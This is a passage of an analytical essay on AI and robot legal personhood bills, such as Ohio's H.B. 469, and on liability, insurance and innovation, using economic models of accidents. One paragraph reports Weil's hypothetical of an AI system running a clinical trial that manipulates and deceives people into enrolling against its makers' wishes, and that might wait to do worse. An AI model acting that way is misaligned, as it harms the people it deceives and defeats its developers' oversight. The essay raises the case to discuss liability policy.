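The most complete text is the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, which Representative Claggett introduced in September 2025. It defines AI as any software, machine or system that can simulate humanlike functions such as learning or problem solving, even by following fixed rules. This definition would cover both a delivery robot and a chess program.

The bill would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes under the laws of this state" and deny them any form of legal personhood. They could not marry, own property, or serve as an officer, director or manager of a company. Anything an AI system earned would belong to the person responsible for its "development, deployment, or operation". The owner is fairly clear when a robot's maker also runs it. But if one company developed the travel agency's booking agent and the agency deployed it, the bill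 does not settle which of them owns the agent's earnings.

Most of the bill concerns liability. An AI system could not be liable for anything, and any harm it caused, even through misuse, would be "the responsibility of the owner or user who directed or employed the AI". Read literally, this makes owners and users strictly liable. If Trudy Perez's accident had happened in Ohio under this bill, she could have claimed against Starship without proving that anyone was careless. But another clause says that poor supervision "may constitute negligence", which would add little if owners always had to pay. A court might therefore decide that the victim still has to prove fault. The word "user" could also cover too many people, since a customer who orders food has arguably employed the robot that delivers it.

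Developers and manufacturers would be liable for defects in design, construction or instructions. They would not be liable for someone else's misuse unless they were negligent or the design was defective. However, the bill defines an owner as anyone who "creates, controls, deploys, operates" or otherwise has authority over an AI system. A company that creates a robot would therefore also be an owner, and the broader clause on owners might apply to it, which would weaken this protection.

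Calling a system "aligned", "ethically trained" or "value locked" would not, on its own, reduce anyone's liability. A company could still offer evidence that its safety measures worked, which is more useful to a court than a label.

The bill also addresses the liability shield that critics of the electronic person feared. Suppose a delivery company puts its robots in a subsidiary with almost no money. An injured pedestrian could hold the parent company liable by proving that someone deliberately underfunded the subsidiary to avoid paying damages, that the corporate structure hid or deflected liability, or that the parent controlled decisions about the AI while using layers of companies to protect itself. She would probably need internal documents to prove any of these. Compulsory insurance would help her more, but the bill does not require it.

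Strohacker (2025) points out in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, prepared for Ohio's legislators, that the bill defines "emergent properties" but never uses the term. The definition covers unanticipated behaviour that nobody specifically programmed, which Calo thought might leave a victim without a perpetrator. The victim would not need a special rule for such behaviour if the clause on owners creates strict liability, but otherwise the problem Calo raised remains.

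According to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469*, the bill is in the House Technology and Innovation Committee. The committee has not reported it, and the full House has not voted on it. The bill will lapse unless the legislature passes it before the current term ends at the end of 2026.

### Keeping a human answerable

The sponsors' most practical argument is about accountability. In SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, Maynard says he wants to ensure companies "can't shift off any accidents onto the AI". The law professor Sital Kalantry shares Chesterman's worry that people hurt by a self-driving car with legal personhood might be unable to hold its maker liable.

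This is a good reason not to turn robots into persons with no money. It is a weaker reason to pass a law now, because the law already treats AI systems as things. Air Canada lost when it argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, even though no such law was in place. A ban on personhood also wouldn't stop a company from denying responsibility by arguing that nobody could have foreseen what its AI did. California's Assembly Bill 316 deals with denials of responsibility more directly by stopping defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy, without mentioning personhood. Another law professor, Michael Froomkin, thinks it would be more useful to settle whether a chatbot is a product or a service.

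Some sponsors also want to protect the special status of human beings. In Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), Senator Mark Pody calls for a line between AI and "God-created life". His co-sponsor, Michele Reneau, mentions chatbots on ballots, AI chief executives, and people who killed themselves after forming attachments to AI. The law does little for people who form such attachments. The judge in the case over Sewell Setzer's death had to consider whether the app was a product, and nobody needed to argue that it was a person.

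In Idaho, AI was a side issue. Nichols told senators that the farming industry had raised the subject because it was worried about personhood for animals. The Idaho Freedom Foundation defended the bill as a protection for property rights, including the right to own and control technology. Nichols's main example involving robots was a brothel planned for Houston in 2018. She said its machines were about to receive workers' rights. Liebman found no sign that anybody had proposed this, and the city banned such businesses.

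### A choice about law and a claim of fact

Ohio's bill treats personhood and sentience together, but a legislature can decide only personhood. It can deny that legal status to robots and grant it to companies, which have no minds, without making a factual mistake about either. Whether a robot is sentient is a question of fact, so if a robot can feel pain, the bill will not change that.

Legislatures do write factual matters into law, for example when they define death or intoxication. Tony Rost, who wrote the Regulatory Review essay and runs The Harder Problem, accepts this but argues that those definitions rest on broad scientific agreement, which does not exist for AI. He cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median estimate of a 25 to 30% chance that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within a decade. When someone asked the Ohio bill's sponsor how he could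 be confident that AI would never have inner experience, he answered "imago dei", the belief that human beings are made in God's image. That belief could be a reason to give human beings a special legal status, but it is not evidence about what machines can feel.

Rost agrees that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness. He objects that the laws would be worded exactly the same whether they were right or wrong about this, and that none includes an expiry date or a scientific review. He also worries that regulators will stop asking about AI's inner states if a statute appears to have settled the matter. As a precedent, he cites a 1996 ban on using federal health money to promote gun control. Funding for research on gun violence then fell by 96%, even though the research remained legal. The comparison is loose, because the AI bills are not about funding.

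His criticism applies more strongly to the bills than to the laws that have passed. The laws in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee address only personhood. The declarations about sentience are in proposals such as Ohio's and Missouri's AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act. The rules on owners, makers and parent companies in Claggett's bill don't depend on its declaration, so he could delete the declaration without weakening them. If he kept it, it could stop a court or agency from considering evidence that a particular robot suffers, and a law protecting robots for their own sake would need that evidence.

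### Can a later legislature change its mind?

Supporters can answer Rost that a legislature is always free to repeal a law. This is less clear for Utah's law, which names the legislature among the bodies that may not grant personhood. The Nonhuman Rights Project (2025), which campaigns for legal rights for animals, sued, arguing that legislators had tried to "forever bar" the courts and all future legislatures from recognising nonhuman persons. The State of Utah (2025) replied that the group had no standing to sue and wanted the court to make policy. A trial court dismissed the case in May 2025 as a dispute it could not properly decide, so the constitutional question remains open.

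The supporters are probably right about legislatures, because one legislature generally cannot bind the next by ordinary statute. A later Utah law that made some AI system a person should therefore override the ban. But until then judges have to follow the ban, when they might otherwise have developed the law case by case. Repeal also depends on enough legislators caring about the subject, even though AI systems cannot vote.

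Rost suggests a ten-year limit, after which legislators would have to renew the law. Alternatively, the law could require a review if a body such as the National Academies found that the science had materially changed. Supporters would lose little either way. If Oklahoma had passed its ban with a ten-year limit and then let it lapse, AI systems there would still legally be things, but the courts would be free again to consider whether they are persons.

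### Do the bans rule out an intermediate status?

An intermediate status might be allowed under a ban on personhood because it would not make the robot a person. The North Dakota and Tennessee laws restrict such a status the least because they only define the word "person." A later statute could let AI agents make contracts for their operators without calling the agents persons. North Dakota's earlier draft might have prevented this because it also covered the rights that come with personhood.

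Idaho's law is harder to interpret. On the traditional theory, anything with a legal right or duty is a person, so the ban would prevent a robot from having even one small right. On Kurki's bundle theory, a robot with one or two incidents of personhood would not be a person, so the ban would allow those incidents. Idaho's law on animals supports this narrower reading. As Liebman notes, the state requires people to give animals food and water and forbids torturing them, yet it denies that animals are persons. It could protect robots in the same way.

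How far Utah's law restricts intermediate statuses depends on whether "the legal rights and obligations of an individual" means any of those rights and obligations or the whole set. If it means any of them, an agency or court in Utah could not give delivery robots a pedestrian's rights and responsibilities, as Virginia's statute does. If it means the whole set, most intermediate statuses are still possible. The legislative debates support the second reading. Senator Michael Kennedy said that the legislature could give the Great Salt Lake a right to "be functional" without making the lake a person, and the bill's sponsor, Walt Brooks, also thought the legislature could expand the rights of a lake or stream.

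Ohio's bill would leave the least room for these proposals, because it forbids specific rights and liabilities of personhood, whatever they are called. An electronic person that paid victims from its own fund would have to own property and bear liability, and the bill forbids both. German-style partial capacity might survive, since the operator would own the assets and pay the damages, but a court could decide that partial capacity is still a "form of legal personhood". The bill would not affect operational agency, because the AI system remains property.

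People may also be able to get around these bans by using a company. Linda Halsey, whose work Liebman discusses, argues that Idaho's ban conflicts with the personhood of AI-run companies. Such a company remains a legal person even if software makes its decisions. Ohio's bill would prevent a company from appointing an AI system as a director, but a human director could still approve everything the system recommended.

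## How does legal classification change the incentive to build safe robots?

A company has less reason to prevent accidents if it can leave the cost to someone else. Supporters of the personhood bans worry that making robots legal persons would let companies do this. Economists can use a simple model of accidents to show how strong the effect could be and when the robot's legal status matters.

### What a precaution is worth to a company

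In this model, a company takes a precaution if it costs less than the liability it avoids. Suppose a company makes and operates its own delivery robots, as Starship does. Each robot has a 2% chance per year of causing an injury that costs the victim $100,000, so the expected harm is $2,000 a year. A rear sensor costing $300 a year would halve the risk, reducing the expected harm to $1,000.

If the company has to pay for every injury in full, the sensor saves it $1,000 a year in damages. The company is $700 better off after paying for the sensor, so it fits one without a regulator requiring it.

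Now suppose that each robot is a separate legal person with a fund of $5,000, and that injured people can claim only against the fund. An accident costs the company at most $5,000, or an average of $100 a year without the sensor and $50 with it. The sensor now saves the company only $50 a year, so the company leaves it out. The victim's injury still costs $100,000, of which she recovers $5,000. The sensor would pay for itself only if the fund held at least $30,000.

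The incentive weakens because the company's losses are capped. A company could get the same cap today by putting each robot in a subsidiary worth $5,000, which is why Ohio's bill has a rule on underfunded subsidiaries. If the law made robots persons but kept their makers liable for any damages the fund didn't cover, the sensor would again save $1,000. Alexander and colleagues accept that safeguards such as compulsory insurance could stop personhood from becoming a loophole, but warn that these would require substantial changes to existing law. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) argues that the more independent the law considers software to be, the harder companies will try to limit their liability for it.

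*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews the economic literature and finds that liability generally improves safety less for customers than for outsiders, because the market already gives customers some protection. A restaurant that buys a robot can choose a safer brand, which gives makers a commercial reason to protect their customers even if no court ever orders them to pay, whereas a pedestrian has no such choice.

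The example involves only one company, but several often share control of a robot or an AI agent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same model to these cases. Liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost, and if several parties can each reduce it, any party that isn't liable will probably do too little. At present, the person who approves an agent's last step may be liable, while the designer of the memory system that caused the mistake is not.

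### Insurance for defendants who cannot pay

A robot with a $5,000 fund is judgment-proof against a $100,000 claim, and so is a start-up with little money. Having few assets can also slightly encourage precautions, since a victim cannot take money already spent on a sensor, but this hardly matters when accidents are rare. In the example, if the company did not buy the sensor, it would lose the $300 to a victim in only one year in a hundred, so the sensor still effectively costs it $297.

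Compulsory insurance can restore the incentive. Suppose the law requires $100,000 of cover for each robot. An insurer that understands the risk will charge about $2,000 a year for a robot without the sensor and $1,000 for a robot with it, plus its own costs. Spending $300 on the sensor therefore cuts the company's premium by $1,000, which gives it the same incentive as if it were liable for the whole injury. The insurance has to be compulsory because no company would voluntarily pay $2,000 a year to avoid an expected loss of $100.

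This works only if the premium depends on the risk. If the insurer can't tell which robots have sensors and charges $2,000 for all of them, the company saves $300 by leaving the sensor out. Economists call it moral hazard when people take less care because somebody else bears the loss. An insurer could make the company pay the first $40,000 of each claim, and the sensor would then save the company $400 a year. But a robot with only $5,000 could not pay that much. Virginia's minimum cover of $100,000 for an operator's whole fleet also gives a large operator little reason to buy sensors.

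There is evidence for compulsory insurance, though it comes from oil and gas. According to the American Economic Association, a 2001 Texas law required drilling companies to buy private insurance for damage that their own assets could not cover. Insurers set premiums partly by each company's safety record. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) used administrative data and found that small companies' environmental performance improved substantially and they produced less. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records.

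Robots may be harder to insure than oil wells. Insurers have few past accidents to learn from, and a software update can suddenly change the risk. But robots record what they do, so an insurer could insist on seeing the logs. Trout describes insurers that spread good safety practices and paid for research, but also some that underpriced cover to win customers or helped clients hide information. He still favours compulsory cover for the most advanced AI companies, limited to catastrophic risks and preferably provided by a specialised insurer that the companies jointly own. He works for a company that insures AI, although he says it did not fund the research.

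A legislature could instead require each company to keep a minimum amount of money available for claims. Trout reports that theorists disagree about whether this or insurance works better. The minimum may work better if the company mainly controls how likely an accident is, as with the sensor, while insurance may work better if the company mainly controls how severe the accident is, as with a lighter robot or softer bumpers.

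*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that the people behind an AI agent may be abroad, dead, untraceable or unable to pay, so the law also needs ways to influence the agent directly. A fine would work only if the agent had stable goals and money helped it pursue them. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) proposes that some agents should have registered capital or insurance, but recognises that an agent facing a penalty might copy itself and obtain new credentials.

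### How many robots should there be?

The sensor only halves the risk, so each robot still causes an average of $1,000 of harm a year. Total harm therefore depends on how many robots are on the street as well as how safe each one is.

Suppose a robot earns $1,200 a year before the company pays for the sensor or any injuries. Under negligence law, a company that fits the sensor has taken reasonable care and owes nothing for the injuries that still happen. After paying $300 a year for the sensor, it makes a profit of $900. But the robot also causes other people $1,000 of expected harm a year, so its overall effect is a net loss of $100. The company will still deploy as many of these robots as it can find work for.

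Under strict liability, the company pays the $1,000 as well and would lose $100 a year on each robot. It will keep the robots off the street unless it can find routes on which they earn more or hurt fewer people. The table compares the rules, assuming that damages fully compensate victims and that the insurer charges only for the expected harm:

| Rule | Sensor? | Company's yearly profit per robot | Expected yearly harm per robot | Does it deploy the robot? |
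|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Yes | $900 | $1,000 | Yes |
| Strict liability | Yes | –$100 | $1,000 | No |
| Robot as a person with a $5,000 fund | No | $1,100 | $2,000 | Yes |
| The same, with $100,000 of risk-priced insurance | Yes | –$100 | $1,000 | No |

The robot with the small fund is both the most profitable and the most dangerous, so a legislature that created such a status without requiring insurance would increase both the number of robots and the danger they pose.

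Negligence law also works less well than the table suggests if a court doesn't know what a careful company would have done. Shavell (2019), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, points out that safety depends on a huge number of engineering decisions. A judge may be able to tell whether a car should have had working brakes, but will struggle to decide whether its sensors should detect black ice or how long its maker should have tested a new material. A strictly liable company has a reason to get all these decisions right, including those a court wouldn't think to examine.

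### When two driverless cars collide

Steven Shavell, a professor of law and economics at Harvard, did much to develop this model of accidents. His main argument about driverless cars is that strict liability in its usual form does not make collisions between them less likely.

If Anna's car and Ben's car collide and each of them loses $25,000, the crash costs $50,000 in total. With no liability, each bears their own loss. Under strict liability, each pays the other $25,000, so both end up in the same position as with no liability. Making the manufacturers pay doesn't help either. They recover the cost from their customers, probably as a fee for each mile driven, and the customers no longer bear their own losses, so Anna still pays for only half of the damage.

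That affects what she buys. If a $300 sensor prevented one such crash a year for every hundred cars fitted with it, it would save $500 per car. But Anna would save only $250, so she would not buy it. She would also drive too much, because she doesn't pay for the risk that each extra mile creates for other people.

Shavell proposes that the owner or manufacturer pay damages to the state rather than to the other driver. Anna then bears her own $25,000 loss and pays another $25,000 for Ben's, either directly or through her mileage fee. Because she faces the full $50,000 cost, she has a reason to buy the sensor and to drive less. She and Ben could insure themselves against their own injuries.

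The obvious problem is that the parties could save $50,000 between them by not reporting the crash. Shavell thinks the state could prevent this because driverless cars will record their movements, and the law could require their systems to report collisions. It would be harder to persuade voters to accept a rule that, like the deodand, gives the money to the state and leaves the victim with nothing from the person who caused the accident.

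Shavell's argument is much weaker for a robot that hits a pedestrian. The robot's operator loses little in the accident, so a company that fully compensates the pedestrian bears almost the whole cost. Shavell accepts that ordinary strict liability may work tolerably well here, provided that careless pedestrians cannot recover damages. Trudy Perez could therefore keep her damages without weakening Starship's incentives much.

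Shavell proves his results mathematically for a competitive market in which buyers choose how safe a car to buy, but he does not test them against accident records. Real buyers may have little idea which company's software is safer.

### Making the maker pay for what is left

In *Liability for robots II*, Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021) propose "manufacturer residual liability", a rule that would compensate victims without relying on buyers to judge safety. An operator whose carelessness causes an accident pays for it, and a victim whose carelessness causes one bears the loss. If both were careful, the manufacturer pays, whether or not the robot was defective. If both were careless, the legislature can choose among the usual ways of dividing the loss.

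The rule is meant to encourage research as well as careful use. In the model, the expected harm is *wzpL/r*. Here *w* and *z* are how much the operator uses the robot and how much the victim does whatever exposes her to it, *p* is the chance of an accident given the care they take, *L* is the loss, and *r* is what the maker spends on developing the robot. Doubling *r* therefore halves the harm. Suppose that $1 million of spending would leave $4 million of expected harm:

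| Maker's spending | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $4 million | $5 million |
| $2 million | $2 million | $4 million |
| $4 million | $1 million | $5 million |

The best amount to spend on research is $2 million, where one more dollar would prevent exactly one dollar of harm. A maker that has to pay for the harm will spend that much. If operators had to pay instead, the maker would have the same incentive only if operators could recognise a safer robot and were willing to pay more for it.

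Under the proposed rule, buyers don't need to know which robots are safer. Makers pay more in damages for dangerous robots and have to charge more for them, so the safer robot becomes the cheaper one. The maker may also charge by the hour or the mile, which discourages operators from using the robot when the risk outweighs the benefit. Guerra and colleagues think makers can pass incentives to operators more easily than operators can pass them to makers, because a maker can measure how much an operator uses a robot but an operator cannot easily measure the quality of the maker's software.

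Makers would have reason to update old robots for free, or to lease robots so that they could replace them. They would also want to install recorders, since a maker could avoid paying by proving that the operator had been careless. In some of the accidents described earlier, the company being sued held the best evidence and had little reason to share it. Under this rule, a victim who had been careful would need that evidence less, because either the maker or the operator would have to pay her.

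If careless operators must pay for their accidents and the maker pays for the rest, a maker that expects many of its operators to be careless has less reason to design a robot that is safe in their hands. In the model, operators always take care to avoid liability, so the maker pays for every accident. Real operators get bored and look at their phones. In the Florida Autopilot case, the driver had reached for his phone, so this rule by itself would have put the loss on him and might have left Tesla owing nothing. Victims would still need ordinary product liability, which Guerra and colleagues would keep for malfunctions.

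Guerra and colleagues designed the rule for robots that a human at least partly operates or supervises. If a robot is fully autonomous, the rule makes the manufacturer strictly liable, with a defence if the victim was careless. They acknowledge that no country uses the rule and that they can offer only "theoretical conjectures" about how it would work.

Moving liability to the maker may change much less when everyone affected has a contract. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models an AI company that sells access to a language model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The agencies bear the cost of the model's mistakes and negotiate the price of access with the AI company. Competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits, but the AI company may spend too little because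 it receives only part of the benefit. Making the AI company liable gives much the same result because it can recover the cost through its fees.

A pedestrian can't bargain with a robot's maker in this way, so it matters more to her than to a travel agency whom the law allows her to sue. In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard increases spending on safety, but a strict one reduces profits and might drive the AI company out of the market. The model covers common, fairly small errors and excludes catastrophes.

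### Harm too large to pay for

Even the richest company could not pay the damages from a large enough disaster. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt its developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy. Once bankruptcy is certain, the company has no financial reason to care whether the disaster kills one million people or two.

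Weil would make developers of the most advanced AI strictly liable, as people who use dynamite or keep tigers are. He would also let courts award punitive damages for near misses. In his example, a drug company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial. The system can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. Ordinary damages would cover their injuries. But the company also used a system that deceives people against its makers' wishes, and another system like it might have waited for a chance to do something much worse. Weil wants the company to pay for taking that risk too.

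This works only if near misses are much more common than disasters. Suppose a developer and its insurers can pay at most $10 billion, and a disaster would cost $1 trillion. If there are 1,000 near misses for every disaster, courts can make developers bear the full expected cost by adding $1 billion to the damages for each near miss. If there are only ten, courts would have to add $100 billion each time, which is more than the developer and its insurers could pay. No one knows the real ratio, and Weil accepts that his proposal would do little about disasters that come without warning.

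Developers might also learn to prevent the near misses without preventing the disaster. A company could train its system never to lie to patients but not change whatever made it willing to deceive people. Weil agreed that this was a danger when replying to readers of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a summary of his law review article. He would base punitive damages on how much the precautions that would have prevented the smaller harm would also have reduced the larger risk. That is sensible, but a court would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened.

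Current American law would not allow most of this. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never occurred. The Supreme Court has also said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional, although judges may consider the harm that was likely to follow. Weil thinks courts have the power to drop the malice requirement and count harm that never occurred, but that legislatures are more likely to make these changes. He also wants legislatures to require more insurance for systems with more dangerous capabilities, so that a developer would have to convince an insurer to cover a system before training or releasing it. He still defended all three parts of the plan in February 2026, according to Harvard College (2026).

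His proposal also rests on argument rather than data, and it has little bearing on delivery robots, because a robot knocking somebody over is not evidence that a trillion-dollar disaster could follow. The proposal might be relevant if the same AI model controlled millions of robots, since a fault that injured one person could injure thousands on the same day.

### Does liability prevent useful inventions?

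A company that has to pay for every injury may decide not to build the robot. Weil replies that liability will deter a developer only when the expected harm approaches the benefits, which is when society should want it deterred. But this assumes that the developer earns most of the benefit its product creates. The delivery robot in the earlier example earns $1,200 a year and costs $1,300, including the harm. If it is worth $1,500 to its customers, society gains $200 from it, yet a strictly liable company would not deploy it.

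The incentive also depends on the liability rule for whatever the robot replaces. Suppose a van with a careful driver would make the same deliveries and cause $1,500 of harm a year. Under negligence law the van's owner would owe nothing, while a strictly liable robot operator would pay for all $1,000 of the harm the robot causes. The company might therefore keep the van, even though it causes more harm. A legislature could avoid this by making both the van's owner and the robot's operator strictly liable.

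The best evidence that liability can stifle innovation comes from medical implants. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, studied what happened after Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990. Its implants had failed, and many patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer. Similar lawsuits followed over silicone breast implants. Suppliers of these materials began to withdraw from the whole implant market, which provided only a small part of their revenue.

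Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants, excluding jaw and breast implants, with patents for other medical devices. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others. The fall was larger for American companies than for foreign ones, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. This suggests that the shortage of materials, and not simply a loss of interest in implants, caused the fall. DuPont's own innovation did not suffer.

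In 1998 Congress protected suppliers of implant materials from liability claims if they had no part in designing or making the implants. Implant patents recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, before subtracting any benefit from fewer failures.

They suggest that the same thing could happen in AI and robotics, where harm is hard to predict and many innovators are start-ups that might go bankrupt. Their account also shows how a maker that cannot pay damages can hold back innovation. When Vitek could not pay, its patients sued a supplier that had earned little from the implants. If robots had their own small funds, injured people might turn to whoever supplied the motors, cameras or chips, and some of those suppliers might stop selling to robot makers. Requiring start-ups to carry enough insurance would protect their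 suppliers as well as their victims.

An exemption like the one Congress passed would suit a company that sells ordinary motors to a robot maker, but it would be a mistake for a company whose AI model controls where the robot goes, because that company can do a lot to make the robot safer.

Evidence on lawsuits against the makers themselves is more reassuring. Galasso and Luo's later study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024), followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was defending a major lawsuit, which took about seven years on average, it was around 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new device in the category concerned. Other companies in that category also slowed down, but by less. The companies' patenting did not slow, and the effect on new devices did not spread to other categories and disappeared soon after the case ended.

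The devices companies introduced during and after the lawsuits were also safer, with fewer links to deaths and injuries. Two older studies that Galasso and Luo discuss also suggest that liability can encourage innovation. Among large American companies in the 1980s, those that spent more on liability insurance tended to spend more on research. And when states reduced doctors' liability for malpractice, patents for medical devices fell, perhaps because doctors had less reason to want safer equipment.

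These studies measure what companies did, unlike the models of Shavell, Guerra and colleagues, and Tsoy. But the studies concern medical devices, which regulators often review before they are sold, whereas a delivery robot may face no comparable review. Nobody appears to have published a similar study of robots or AI agents. The medical evidence gives legislators a good reason to be careful about which company they make liable, but only a weak reason to exempt robot makers.

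### Does protecting robots make them worse neighbours?

The law on damage to robots can affect their design too. When robots annoy people, people block them, kick them or complain to the city, so operators currently have a reason to make their robots tolerable. They would have less reason if the law severely punished anyone who interfered with a robot.

Suppose interference costs an operator $600 a year for each robot, and software costing $200 would halve this by making the robot give way on crowded sidewalks. The operator buys the software because it saves $300. Now suppose a harsh new offence deters most people from interfering, which cuts the cost to $200. The software would save only $100, so the operator does not buy it. The robot is still unpleasant to walk past, and pedestrians have lost their influence over how it behaves.

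No one seems to have tested whether penalties for vandals change how operators design or use robots. The closest theoretical work is a model by Guerra and colleagues, in which people who don't bear the remaining cost of an activity do too much of it. By the same logic, an operator that bears no cost when its robots inconvenience people would send too many robots down a narrow sidewalk, though this example is only an illustration.

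However, vandalism is a poor way to make operators behave responsibly. People who kick robots for money or an online audience don't single out the badly behaved ones, so the operator learns little from the damage except that it needs stronger lids and more cameras. Even a peaceful protest may have nothing to do with a robot's design. Carolyn Marvin blocks robots because they replace human couriers, which they would do even if they were more polite.

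A city can protect robots from damage and still charge their operators for the trouble the robots cause. In the example, it could charge a fee for each minute that a robot blocks a ramp or a doorway. Unlike a kick, this fee can depend on how much the robot gets in people's way. If the fees came to $300 a year and the software halved them too, the software would save the operator $250 in all and again be worth buying. California already imposes similar penalties on companies whose driverless cars obstruct emergency responders.
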